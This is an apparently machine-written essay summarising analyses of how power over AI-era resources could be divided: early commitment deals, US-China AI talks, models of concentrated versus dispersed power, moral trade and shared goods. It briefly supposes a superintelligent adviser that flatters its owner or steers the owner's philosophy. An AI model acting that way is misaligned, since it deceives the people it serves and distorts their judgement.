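Both sides might keep a deal that they should never have made. Forethought worries that people will later see that they reasoned poorly, given what they could have known when they signed. The Russians who sold their vouchers are one example. Someone who regrets buying insurance because no disaster happened hasn't necessarily made this kind of mistake. Societies already stop children from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts to prevent such poorly reasoned choices. A government that signed away part of the future would also be choosing for people who never had a say.

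One safeguard is to cap what anyone can commit. Forethought suggests, as an illustration, that no individual could stake more than 10% of an eventual claim on future resources. A similar cap on the great powers would keep most of the benefit of a deal if they have logarithmic utility. Suppose they agree only that the winner of the race will leave the loser about 1,000 of the 10,000 units. If each is equally likely to win, each values this arrangement as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for a race without a deal and 5,000 for an even split. In utility, the small pledge provides about 87% of the gain that an even split would provide over a race without a deal. Keeping the pledge also lowers the winner's utility only slightly, from 4 to about 3.95.

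The cap limits what either side can lose through bad judgement, but it does little to keep power dispersed, because the powers would still race and one of them would still control 90% of everything.

Another safeguard is a voiding clause. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, and Forethought suggests that the parties to an early deal could let an agreed future AI model cancel it if the model found that they had seriously misjudged the terms. The model would have to distinguish a real mistake from regret about losing. Between great powers, if cancelling the deal meant returning to a race, the side that had pulled ahead would have the most to gain from calling the deal a mistake. The clause would therefore have to guarantee the weaker side some minimum even if the deal were cancelled, or that side would lose the protection it had bargained for.

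Forethought also considers testing whether people understand a deal before they can enter it, and restricting how they use what they gain, for instance by forbidding weapons. It concludes that some early deals with safeguards would be much better than none, and favours gradually allowing the most promising kinds. For deals between great powers, the calculation above supports starting with a modest pledge that is hard to cancel.

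### What the United States and China have agreed

Talks between the US and Chinese governments haven't reached this subject. On September 20, 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At their summit in Washington later that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to an alert channel and to what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

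On November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

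None of these reported agreements concerns sharing resources or power. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump described the contest much as Forethought models it. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence.

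The incident channel could still reduce one kind of private information by helping each government tell an accident from an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. A power-sharing deal would require each side to know how capable the other's systems were, and the channel wouldn't reveal that.

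The military understanding might even make such a deal harder to enforce. A self-binding system is useful because it would retaliate even when its owner no longer wanted to, and a jointly built AI army would have to be able to act against either government. If the two countries insist that humans take part in every major military decision, they have ruled out fully autonomous versions of both.

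## Whether diminishing value is a reason to disperse power

Even if the United States and China agreed to share power and kept the agreement, other people could reasonably object. Forethought generally welcomes such deals because they improve the prospects of everyone who signs them and make nobody else worse off. But two powers can't easily divide the future between them without making others worse off, because everyone else has to live with the result.

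The same problem affects plans that try to include other countries. In the scenario *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project recommends a US-China agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic objects that the plan would ban a training method if a majority of nations thought it unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. The critic argues that agreements normally limit what the strong can do, while this one would mainly help them use their strength in an informed way.

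A judge's valuation can also curve differently from the parties' utilities. Suppose A and B have square-root utility and can either split 100 units or race for all of them at even odds. Both prefer to split. The judge thinks one of them has the right values but doesn't know which, and she cares only about how much that one gets. If her valuation is linear, she is indifferent between splitting and racing, because she expects 50 units to go to the right party either way. The paperclip and staple factions were themselves indifferent, but a judge might not be. We therefore can't infer from the parties' willingness to share whether the judge should want them to.

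### Ten factions, one of them right

Suppose exactly one of ten factions has the right values, meaning those the judge would endorse after enough reflection, and the other nine would achieve nothing she values. She thinks each faction is equally likely to be the right one. Let v(s) be the value of giving the right faction a share s of all power, with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1.

If one of the ten factions, chosen at random, gets everything, it has a 10% chance of being the right one, so the expected value is 0.10. If all ten get equal shares, the right faction certainly gets a tenth, which is worth v(0.1).

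| Value of a share s | Ten equal shares | One holder chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| √s (concave) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| s (linear) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| s² (convex) | 0.01 | 0.10 |

This is Jensen's inequality again, applied to the judge instead of the parties.

Dispersal helps less when more of the factions have the right values. If three of the ten do, equal shares are worth 0.55 under square-root value and a single holder is worth 0.30, so the advantage of dispersal falls from about threefold to less than twofold. The advantage disappears if all ten have the same values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* notes that people who seize power together would probably be much more alike than people chosen at random. Ten employees of one AI company who took over the world might count as a single faction.

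Suppose instead that the judge is 40% sure that one faction is right and splits the remaining 60% evenly among the other nine. With square-root value, giving her favourite everything has an expected value of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for equal shares. Giving it 80% and each of the others about 2% is better still, at 0.45. A concave valuation is therefore a reason to give every plausible faction something, but some of those shares may be very small.

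It isn't clear that the judge's valuation should be concave. Forethought assumes the correct moral view is linear in resources, and bases its case for diversity mainly on trade, shared projects and better reflection. It adds that diminishing returns are plausible and would probably strengthen that case.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* gives one reason to expect value to grow in proportion to resources. Extra luxuries quickly become less valuable, but a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and could support about a thousand times as many years of life. The author concludes that people with few resources would die far sooner than necessary, and objects to making that inequality permanent. But the total years of life would be the same whoever owned the galaxies, so the objection depends on caring about fairness or thinking that a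 person's first million years matter more than the next million.

The ten-faction example also assumes that the wrong factions do no harm. Suppose instead that one of them would do terrible things, and that the harm it does and the good the right faction does each rise with the square root of the faction's share. Equal shares then produce 0.32 of good and 0.32 of harm. Giving everything to one faction chosen at random produces an average of 0.10 of each. The good and harm cancel out in both cases, so the judge has no reason to prefer dispersal even though the value of good outcomes is concave.

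If harm is proportional to a faction's share, equal shares produce only 0.10 of harm and dispersal is better again. The argument therefore works only if good has more sharply diminishing returns than harm. Extortion is a problem for the argument because a faction that uses it might do enormous damage with a small share.

### When a small share achieves little

A faction might need some minimum share of power, perhaps to train its own advanced AI system or defend its territory, just as one party needed 6,000 units to send a ship to another star. Suppose a share s is worth √s if it is at least 20% and zero otherwise. The next table shows what happens when several of the ten factions, chosen at random, divide power equally.

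| Number of holders | Value with no minimum share | Value with a 20% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0 |

With the minimum usable share, the best number of holders is five. The right faction has only an even chance of being among them, but if it is, its share is large enough to use. A judge who knew that a minimum existed, but not its size, would have to weigh the gain from including more factions against the risk of making every share too small to use.

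Some goods need common rules or common funding. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes how hard it would be to trade between distant parts of a galaxy with no government. One trader, Earl, might keep his side of a bargain for two million years while his partner, Andy, cheats. Even if Earl then stops, Andy has already gained a great deal, and news of his cheating may take even longer to reach his other partners. Scientific research and defence against aliens would also be hard to fund, because no one could tax those who benefited.

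One remedy is to equip every probe sent to settle other stars with a system that enforces common rules. Owners could then use their own resources in very different ways under a single authority. Ownership and the power to enforce rules can therefore be dispersed to different degrees, so a case for unified enforcement is not necessarily a case for giving one faction everything.

Dispersal may also need a common authority to last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be about nine times what it was at the start, and the United States could easily crush China. Plan A tries to prevent this by confining AI-assisted growth to special zones that all the parties monitor. Without such controls, an equal division could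 still slowly lead to a single winner.

Giving power to more people also raises the chance that one of them will do something catastrophic. Forethought considers a "destroyer" who could wreck the universe by triggering false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a different physical state. Such a person might want the destruction for its own sake, or might threaten it to extort concessions and then have to carry it out. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one actor could do so much damage alone.

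In the ten-faction example with square-root value, suppose each faction that holds power has an independent chance d of destroying everything. Ten equal shares are then worth 0.32 × (1 − d)¹⁰, and a single holder is worth 0.10 × (1 − d). Dispersal is better as long as d is below about 12%. With 1,000 factions, only one of them right, the limit falls to about 0.35%, and with a million it falls to about 1 in 145,000. The judge can therefore accept some danger for the sake of diversity, but the acceptable danger per holder shrinks quickly as the number of holders grows. If her valuation is linear, any chance of destruction makes a single holder better.

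### The case for a single holder

Some people who worry about destructive technology think concentrated power would be safer. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, a debate with the writer cousin_it, Seth Herd argues that putting one person in charge of an obedient superintelligence would be less dangerous than giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world.

Herd thinks most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. A ruler with a superintelligent servant could improve everyone's life just by asking, so even slight goodwill might be enough. Unlike past rulers, a completely secure ruler wouldn't have to fear that rivals would overthrow them and torture their family to death, and could reflect for a very long time with excellent advice. Herd expects that most people who did so would end up with roughly libertarian utilitarian values, with some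 quirks of their own. He doesn't think a good outcome depends on this change, since he expects ordinary human values to produce good results when combined with great power and intelligence.

He also argues that dispersal would be safe only if defence beat attack in every kind of conflict. If a small group could secretly build even one weapon that nobody could stop, good defences against all the others wouldn't help. Somebody would then have to prevent dangerous uses of AI everywhere, which would require a great deal of central power.

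Cousin_it replies that defences improve along with weapons. He thinks small groups are most likely to build weapons that copy themselves, such as engineered diseases and computer worms, and that the world will keep getting better at resisting these. He grants that these defences might not cover every threat, but considers the danger from an all-powerful ruler much more certain.

Other readers question the claim about moral improvement. One argues that people often improve because something in their lives feels wrong, and a ruler with endless distractions might never feel that. This reader imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever she asks for and faces challenges only on request. She would probably not grow into the best version of herself, and it isn't obvious that an adult would do much better. The ruler's AI could also steer the ruler towards almost any philosophy or religion, depending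 on how its developers had trained it.

The two parts of Herd's case support each other, as the ten-faction example shows. If nine of the ten factions would use power well, a single holder chosen at random is worth 0.90, and ten equal shares are worth 0.95 under square-root value. This gain is so small that dispersal stops being worthwhile if each holder has a 0.6% chance of destroying everything. The limit was 12% when only one faction was right. Someone who trusts most people with absolute power should therefore worry much more about proliferation than about who rules. Someone who trusts few people should accept considerably more risk to keep power dispersed.

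Herd is far from certain. He estimates that less than 1% of people, perhaps much less, are sadistic towards most others, but notes that malevolent people are more common in positions of power. He doesn't want anyone to build an obedient superintelligence, and would prefer an AI with good values of its own or no superintelligence at all. He rejects both concentrated power and unrestricted access ("we should do neither"), but thinks people may have to choose between them.

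One reader in the debate proposes an intermediate arrangement that would keep something like the present system, in which AI companies sell broad access but block help with weapons. The public would choose the restrictions more democratically, and it would be much harder for a company, a group of hackers or a head of state to take control of the AI. Plan A, another intermediate arrangement, goes further. Around 2040, once its developers were very certain that AI was trustworthy, AI would take over what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, while people continued to make policy. The AI would refuse a nuclear launch order from someone attempting a coup.

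Both proposals centralise the power to prevent disasters and leave other decisions with many people. This answers much of the argument about proliferation without requiring anyone to trust a single ruler's character. But an authority able to stop every dangerous project could probably stop its political opponents too. These arrangements would keep power dispersed only if nobody could secretly change what the authority was allowed to prevent.

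### A permanent domain for an autocracy

A treaty that avoids a single world ruler might still leave some people under a dictator forever. In Plan A, the United States and China first control AI development together. Each country can then give its AI systems its own values, or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the systems bargain over any conflicts. Later, governments and superintelligent AI work out how to divide the galaxies.

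Critics worry that such a treaty would give an autocratic government, or a single dictator, permanent power over an enormous number of future people. Even if most of these people had lives worth living, they would depend entirely on the ruler's wishes, which the critics find disturbing. The critics don't claim to have a better alternative, and some acknowledge that refusing to share could lead to something worse.

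Whether the treaty increases expected harm depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the harm an autocracy does is proportional to its share of power, so a share s causes harm h × s. Without a treaty, it has a probability q of winning everything and otherwise gets nothing. The expected harm is then q × h. Under a treaty that gives it a share s for certain, the harm is s × h. Sharing therefore increases expected harm only if

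s > q.

If China has a 20% chance of winning, a treaty that gave it 15% would reduce the expected harm from autocracy by a quarter. An even split would make that harm two and a half times as large as it would be without a treaty, and equal shares per person, which would give China about 80%, would make it four times as large. A division can therefore look fair by an ordinary standard and still fail this test. The Nash solution for two powers with logarithmic utility comes close to passing because it closely follows the odds of winning. It gives China 21.5%, slightly above the 20% limit.

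If the loser of a race would keep something, the limit is the autocracy's average share without a treaty. For example, if the winner got 90% and the loser kept 10%, China would expect 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. The Nash solution in that case gives it 27.7%.

The limit changes a great deal if harm isn't proportional to the share.

| Harm from a share s | Largest share that doesn't increase expected harm, if q is 20% |
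|---|---|
| √s | 4% |
| s | 20% |
| s² | 45% |

The first row applies to an autocracy that could do most of its harm with few resources, for instance by torturing its enemies. The last row applies to one that would become much worse if it ruled everywhere, because its subjects would have nowhere to flee and no other society to compare with their own. Both are plausible, so people who disagree about the treaty may just be thinking of different kinds of harm.

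The test so far assumes that the other power is harmless. But *How to make the future better* says that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the United States would become an autocracy, whether it won everything or shared power. The limit on China's share would still be 20%, because the new risk applies equally to every unit the United States holds.

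If sharing power made an American autocracy less likely, the limit on China's share would rise. Suppose the chance of an American autocracy is 30% after total American victory but only 20% under a treaty. Without a treaty, the expected share of the world under autocracy is 20% + 80% × 30%, or 44%. With a treaty, China's share could be up to 30% without raising that figure. But a lasting rivalry might give American leaders an excuse for emergency powers, which would lower the limit.

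Some people would reject the treaty even if it passed the test. They might think it is worse to knowingly grant a dictator a permanent domain than to risk him taking one. They could also object to the permanence, since a smaller expected harm now does little to compensate people who can never change their government.

A treaty could meet part of this objection by guaranteeing basic rights, including a right to leave, or by dividing resources in stages. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* describes a suggestion in Plan A's supporting material that governments distribute 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. If China received 21.5% of the first round, it would permanently hold about 2% of the total. Later rounds would let people correct mistakes, unless the holders of the first shares had become strong enough to dictate how the rest were divided.

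### Reasons that don't depend on curvature

A judge with a linear valuation may still have good reasons to prefer dispersed power. Forethought mentions that extreme concentration is unfair, that it often comes about through illegitimate means such as coups, and that these means tend to select bad rulers. It leaves these reasons out of its models but says they would probably favour spreading power more widely than the models imply. Many people also think that power makes its holders worse.

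Legitimacy matters even if the ruler has the right values. A company that took over the world and then governed well would still have taken away everyone else's say in their future, and everyone would live at its mercy. Someone who cares about legitimacy can therefore object to concentrated power without predicting any other harm. But legitimacy depends on how people gain power as well as how many hold it. Ten generals who carry out a coup together are no more legitimate than one, and a treaty between two governments could disperse power without the consent of most of the people it affects.

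The way power is divided also affects how people behave beforehand. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that if people expect to keep forever whatever they own when AGI arrives, they will take reckless risks to own more and will resist safety measures that might delay their gains. It suggests giving everyone a share that nobody can sell. That would reduce the incentive to race, since getting richer or winning sooner would not increase anyone's share. But the ban on selling would also prevent some trades that both sides wanted.

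Selection changes the odds in the ten-faction example. Suppose a struggle for power rewards ruthlessness, so the right faction has a 5% chance of winning instead of 10%. With linear value, a single winner has an expected value of 0.05, and ten equal shares are worth 0.10. The judge now prefers dispersal even though her valuation isn't concave. With convex value she would still prefer a single winner, because equal shares are worth only 0.01.

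This gives her a reason to want equal shares, but not necessarily to want a bargain between the factions. If shares in the bargain matched the odds of winning, the right faction would get only 5%, which under linear value is no better than letting the factions fight. Selection for ruthlessness would lower its share as much as its chance of winning. A judge who worries about selection should therefore favor a division that doesn't depend on who would win a struggle, such as equal shares for every person.

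Power can also corrupt the winner after the struggle is over. People behave well partly because they need others' help and approval, and someone with absolute power needs neither. If sole power turned half of well-meaning rulers into bad ones, the value of a single holder chosen at random would again fall from 0.10 to 0.05. Holders of smaller shares would still depend on one another, so they might change less.

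Herd thinks secure power would instead improve a ruler's values. If it raised a random ruler's chance of ending up with the right values from 10% to 40%, concentration would be worth 0.40. Assuming that shared power improved nobody, ten equal shares would be worth only 0.32 under square-root value. A disagreement about human character can therefore matter more than the shape of the judge's valuation. There is little direct historical evidence on this question, because no ruler has ever been completely secure, and those who became cruel usually had rivals to fear.

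Selection and corruption also call for different remedies. Choosing a ruler by lottery would remove the advantage that ruthless people have in a struggle for power, but it wouldn't stop power from corrupting the winner. Preventing that requires other people strong enough to refuse the ruler's orders, so she can't hold all the power.

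## How many powerholders: models of trade, shared goods and destruction

Even a judge with a linear valuation can gain from dispersed power if most other people's wants are easy to meet. People who need only a small part of the universe will trade away the rest for very little, so someone with the right values could end up with far more than her initial share. But she needs something to trade with, and the number of powerholders (people or groups with a real share in deciding how the future's resources are used) affects the odds that anyone with the right values is among them.

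### Trading across moral views

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives an everyday example of such a trade. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul eats meat, thinks animals don't matter morally, and gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty for as long as he gives up meat. Neither would have made the sacrifice for its own sake, but each thinks what the other does in return is well worth it.

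Moorhouse and MacAskill's division of the galaxies, in which utilitarians take everything beyond the Milky Way, works the same way. Suppose a million equally useful galaxies are within reach. Utilitarians own 1% of each, and everyone else owns the other 99% but cares only about the Milky Way. If the utilitarians trade their share of the Milky Way for everyone else's share of the other 999,999 galaxies, they go from 1% of what they want to 99.9999%, and everyone else goes from 99% to 100%.

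Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts airtight, but no contract can show what someone would have done without it. Ord also points out that a person who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, someone with no use for a distant galaxy could announce plans to fill it with something worthless, hoping to be paid not to.

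Two groups with linear views can't make the galaxy trade, because both want every galaxy. They might still cooperate on a hybrid good, which serves both views with the same resources. For example, a group that cares only about bliss and one that cares only about wisdom could create a society that is both blissful and wise. If the groups have equal resources and each thinks this society is 90% as good as its own ideal, each gets 90% of what it wants instead of 50%. If each thinks it is only 40% as good, both do better by pursuing their own ideals separately.

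Forethought doubts that good hybrids often exist for linear views. Each such view probably implies a very specific best use of matter, and one arrangement is unlikely to come close to two specific ideals. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Two religious groups that each want the universe filled with worship of their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Parties with linear views can still gain from other differences, such as how soon they want resources, or how willing they are to bet that aliens haven't already settled a distant galaxy. But a party with a linear view will usually gain most from trade if few other powerholders have linear views.

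### Rare good actors and their rivals

In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought uses this idea to estimate how many powerholders there should be. It divides powerholders into three kinds:

- Bodhisattvas have the right values, which in the model means wanting to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings.
- Rivals also want as many resources as they can get, but for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
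- Easygoers have diminishing returns, and care about the Milky Way but not much about anything beyond it.

After an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, the powerholders buy space resources at auction. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, which leaves the rest cheap. In the model, bodhisattvas and rivals have equal wealth on average, so they divide the rest in proportion to their numbers. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

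Suppose there are N powerholders, and each has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. The chance that all of them are easygoers is (1 − p − q)^N, and in that case the future has no value by the judge's standard. Otherwise, somebody wants the distant galaxies. Each person who wants them has a probability p/(p + q) of being a bodhisattva, so that is also the bodhisattvas' expected share, however many such people there are. The expected value of the future is therefore

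p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, this is about 9% with 1,000 powerholders, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with 100,000. Adding more powerholders after that makes almost no difference, because they include about as many rivals as bodhisattvas.

Without trade, bodhisattvas would control one ten-thousandth of resources on average whether there was one powerholder or a billion, so a judge who values resources linearly would have no reason to prefer either number. Trade makes her valuation of power concave, even though her valuation of resources is still linear. If rivals hold 0.01% of all power, bodhisattvas get half of the distant galaxies with 0.01% of power, 91% with 0.1%, and 99% with 1%.

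This result depends on how easygoing the majority is. If each easygoer spent 1% of her wealth on distant galaxies, perhaps because she liked the idea of owning one, the bodhisattvas' share would fall from 50% to about 1%. Rivals might also be common, especially if wealth and reflection make many people's wants linear. If a tenth of powerholders were rivals and one in 10,000 were a bodhisattva, the expected value of the future would be only 0.1% of its possible value, however many powerholders there were.

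Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought multiplies three rough guesses: that 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1–100% of those start from the right moral intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. Forethought thinks rivals may be about as common, because they too have to care what happens in distant places and times.

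Because of this uncertainty, Forethought finds logarithmic returns to adding powerholders, meaning that each tenfold increase adds about the same value. Suppose bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common, at a rate equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The expected value is about 15% with 100 powerholders, 31% with 10,000 and 48% with a million, because each hundredfold increase makes a bodhisattva likely to be present under one more of the three rates. Forethought estimates that these gains end at roughly 100,000 to a million powerholders.

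### Adding destroyers

Forethought then adds destroyers to the model, where the presence of even one makes the future worth nothing. They include people who might trigger vacuum decay and what Forethought calls locusts, who might want to spread through space as fast as possible and so set off a race that wastes most of the resources there.

If each powerholder has a probability d of being a destroyer, the chance that there are none is (1 − d)^N. Subtracting the chance that everyone is an easygoer leaves the chance that there are no destroyers and at least one person who wants the distant galaxies. The expected value is therefore

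p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N].

For small probabilities, this is largest when N is about ln(1 + (p + q)/d)/(p + q). If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000 people and destroyers are 1 in 100,000, the best N is about 15,000. The last column of the table assumes only a 10% chance that a single person could destroy everything.

| Powerholders | No destroyers | Destroyers are 1 in 100,000 | 10% chance that destruction is possible |
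|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% | 43% |
| 15,000 | 48% | 41% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% | 45% |

If it were certain that one person could destroy everything, having a million powerholders would be disastrous. If there is only a 10% chance of this, the best number rises to about 28,000, which gives an expected value of 49%. A million powerholders would lower that only to 45%, while 1,000 would lower it to 9%. Someone who thinks such destruction is unlikely should therefore worry more about having too few powerholders than too many.

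Forethought thinks this is rather unlikely, partly because other powerholders could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment not to do it. It puts destroyers somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, which it calls a wild guess, and finds that adding powerholders then helps up to about 10,000. If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000, the best number of powerholders is about 5,500 when destroyers are 1 in 10,000 and about 50,000 when they are 1 in 100 million. The best number also depends on how rare bodhisattvas are. If they and rivals were each only one in a million, and destroyers were 1 in 100,000, it would be about 91,000, but the future would still achieve only about 3% of its possible value.

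Herd, who defended a single ruler in his debate with cousin_it, disputes the assumption that destruction is unlikely. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), he argues that AI able to invent weapons and build better AI would keep changing what each person could do, so no balance of power between people would be stable. He asks those who favour wide distribution to explain exactly how it would produce stability instead of a struggle that the most vicious would win.

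Herd also thinks most people would turn out well with secure power, which amounts to a very high p. If 90% of people were bodhisattvas and 5% were rivals, a single powerholder would be worth 90% and two would be worth almost 95%, so there would be hardly any reason to add more. He gives a 1–10% chance that the person most likely to gain control would produce a truly horrible outcome. He thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, because a cruel member would have much less influence if the AI roughly averaged the group's wishes.

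### Learning from other powerholders

The models so far treat each person's values as fixed, but powerholders may change one another's minds. Forethought worries that a lone dictator would be surrounded by yes-men, and that a like-minded group might be little better. Going from one powerholder to between 10 and 100 gives most of the benefit of having equals who disagree, provided they talk to one another. Herd expects a superintelligent adviser to be honest unless its owner asks for flattery, which would make human critics less important. But an owner who dislikes criticism could easily ask for flattery.

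A larger group might include someone with an unusual moral view that contains an insight everyone else has missed. With enough wealth and AI labour, that person could develop the view and persuade others. But if even one powerholder told her AI to find the best case for every known moral view and to invent millions more, nobody would need to hold that view already. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, so diversity helps reflection in this way only up to about 10,000 powerholders.

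### Shared goods

Even people who want as much as possible for themselves may care a little about the same things. Ord gives the example of Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would largely cancel out, and both would rather spend the $2,000 on fighting poverty, so they agree to give it to Oxfam instead.

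This kind of cooperation can produce enormous gains when many people take part. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values a galaxy full of simulations of herself a thousand times as much as a galaxy full of flourishing strangers, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. If they act alone, each fills her galaxy with simulations of herself. If they all agree to create flourishing strangers instead, each gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, which makes her a thousand times better off by her own standards.

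The flourishing strangers are a moral public good, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides the resources. Nobody in the example has diminishing returns. With hybrid goods, two people with equal resources can at most double what they get, and a hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly ideal for a hundred different views. A moral public good can produce gains that large even if each person values it only a little, as long as enough people do. If each person values it at a fraction m of her private good, a deal is worthwhile when at least 1/m people take part, which means at least 1,000 people in the galaxy example.

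Forethought also gives an example with $100 trillion and 10 billion people. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what she spends on her basic needs, y is what she spends on private projects such as simulations of herself, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
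| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone spends $400 on basic needs, the point at which another dollar there adds only 0.025 to her utility, and puts the rest into private projects. Under a deal that binds all 10 billion people, each dollar she gives to the shared good brings in 10 billion dollars, which adds 0.05 to her utility. That is twice what a private project offers, so she spends only $100 on basic needs and gives everything else to the shared good. Her utility rises from 260 to 505. With 4 billion people, each dollar given would add 0.02, less than a private project offers, and nobody would want the deal.

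How good the deal looks to an outside judge depends on which goals people happen to share. They might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave most of space as a nature reserve. They might also prefer a deal with a smaller group. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values national glory at a hundredth of her private good and a universal good at a ten-thousandth. She joins a billion fellow nationalists in funding glory because that multiplies the value of her contribution 10 million times, while joining all 10 billion people in funding the universal good would multiply it only a million times.

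### Making everyone pay

Each person in these examples would do even better if the others paid and she didn't. Milton Friedman described this problem in 1962. He wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, but that he benefited equally whoever paid to relieve it, so people might be willing to give only if everyone else did.

A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove the temptation to let others pay, but one irrational person could block it. If it instead takes effect once 90% sign, anyone who expects enough others to sign can refuse and save her money. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people each value the shared good at 1% of their private goods, such a contract has only about a 33% chance of succeeding.

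Larger groups have more to gain, but each signature is less likely to decide whether the contract takes effect. Suppose 100 million people each value the shared good at 0.001% of their private goods, and each can sign a contract to pay $1. If the contract takes effect, each person gets a benefit worth $900. But even when the result is expected to be as close as possible, the chance that one signature decides it is only about 1 in 7,500, so signing produces an expected benefit of about 12 cents. Forethought puts the contract's chance of success at 0.001%. If people valued the good a hundred times as much, signing would produce about $12 in expected benefits, and the contract's chance of success would be 99%.

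Superintelligence might not solve this problem. If people could change their own values, someone who expected to receive such a contract could make herself stop caring about the shared good. She could then honestly refuse, and others would pay for what she originally wanted, but if everyone did this, nobody would pay for it.

Forethought therefore prefers that power be widely dispersed, under a government that can tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for. One commenter on *Moral public goods*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, similarly says that states succeed in feeding the hungry partly because they can use force.

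Taxation could conflict with the trade that helps bodhisattvas. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people might ban something that only a minority values highly. A government with the power to tax every galaxy could take the distant ones from the few people who had bought them and spend the proceeds on something the majority liked slightly more. Taxation and trade can both work only if the government can tax people but can't take everything a minority owns or forbid them to use it as they wish.

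### When wider distribution doesn't help

Forethought checked several other utility functions and found that coordination always increased spending on shared goods or left it unchanged. Dispersing resources sometimes reduced this spending, as it can when each person's utility is √x + 0.1√g, where x is private spending and g is total spending on the shared good.

| Who controls the resources | Share spent on the shared good |
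|---|---|
| One person | 1% |
| 100 people acting alone | 0.01% |
| 100 people who coordinate | 50% |

One very rich person soon runs out of good ways to spend money on herself, so she gives some to the shared good. If her wealth were split equally among a hundred people, each would still have plenty of private uses for their share. Without coordination, dispersal therefore makes things worse, because less money goes to the shared good.

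Adding powerholders can reduce shared spending at first and increase it later, even when they can coordinate. Suppose 1,000 units of resources are split equally, and each person values her first unit of private spending at 1 and any further private spending at nothing. She values each unit of shared spending at 0.0005. A single owner spends 1 unit on herself and 999 on the shared good. A hundred owners spend 900 on it in total, and a thousand owners spend nothing, because each needs her only unit for herself. Coordinating doesn't help the thousand, since if they all gave their units, each would gain only 0.5 from the shared good and lose 1 in private value. With 10,000 owners, each has a tenth of a unit. If they all gave it up, each would lose 0.1 in private value and gain 0.5 from the shared good, so they would agree to spend all 1,000 units on it.

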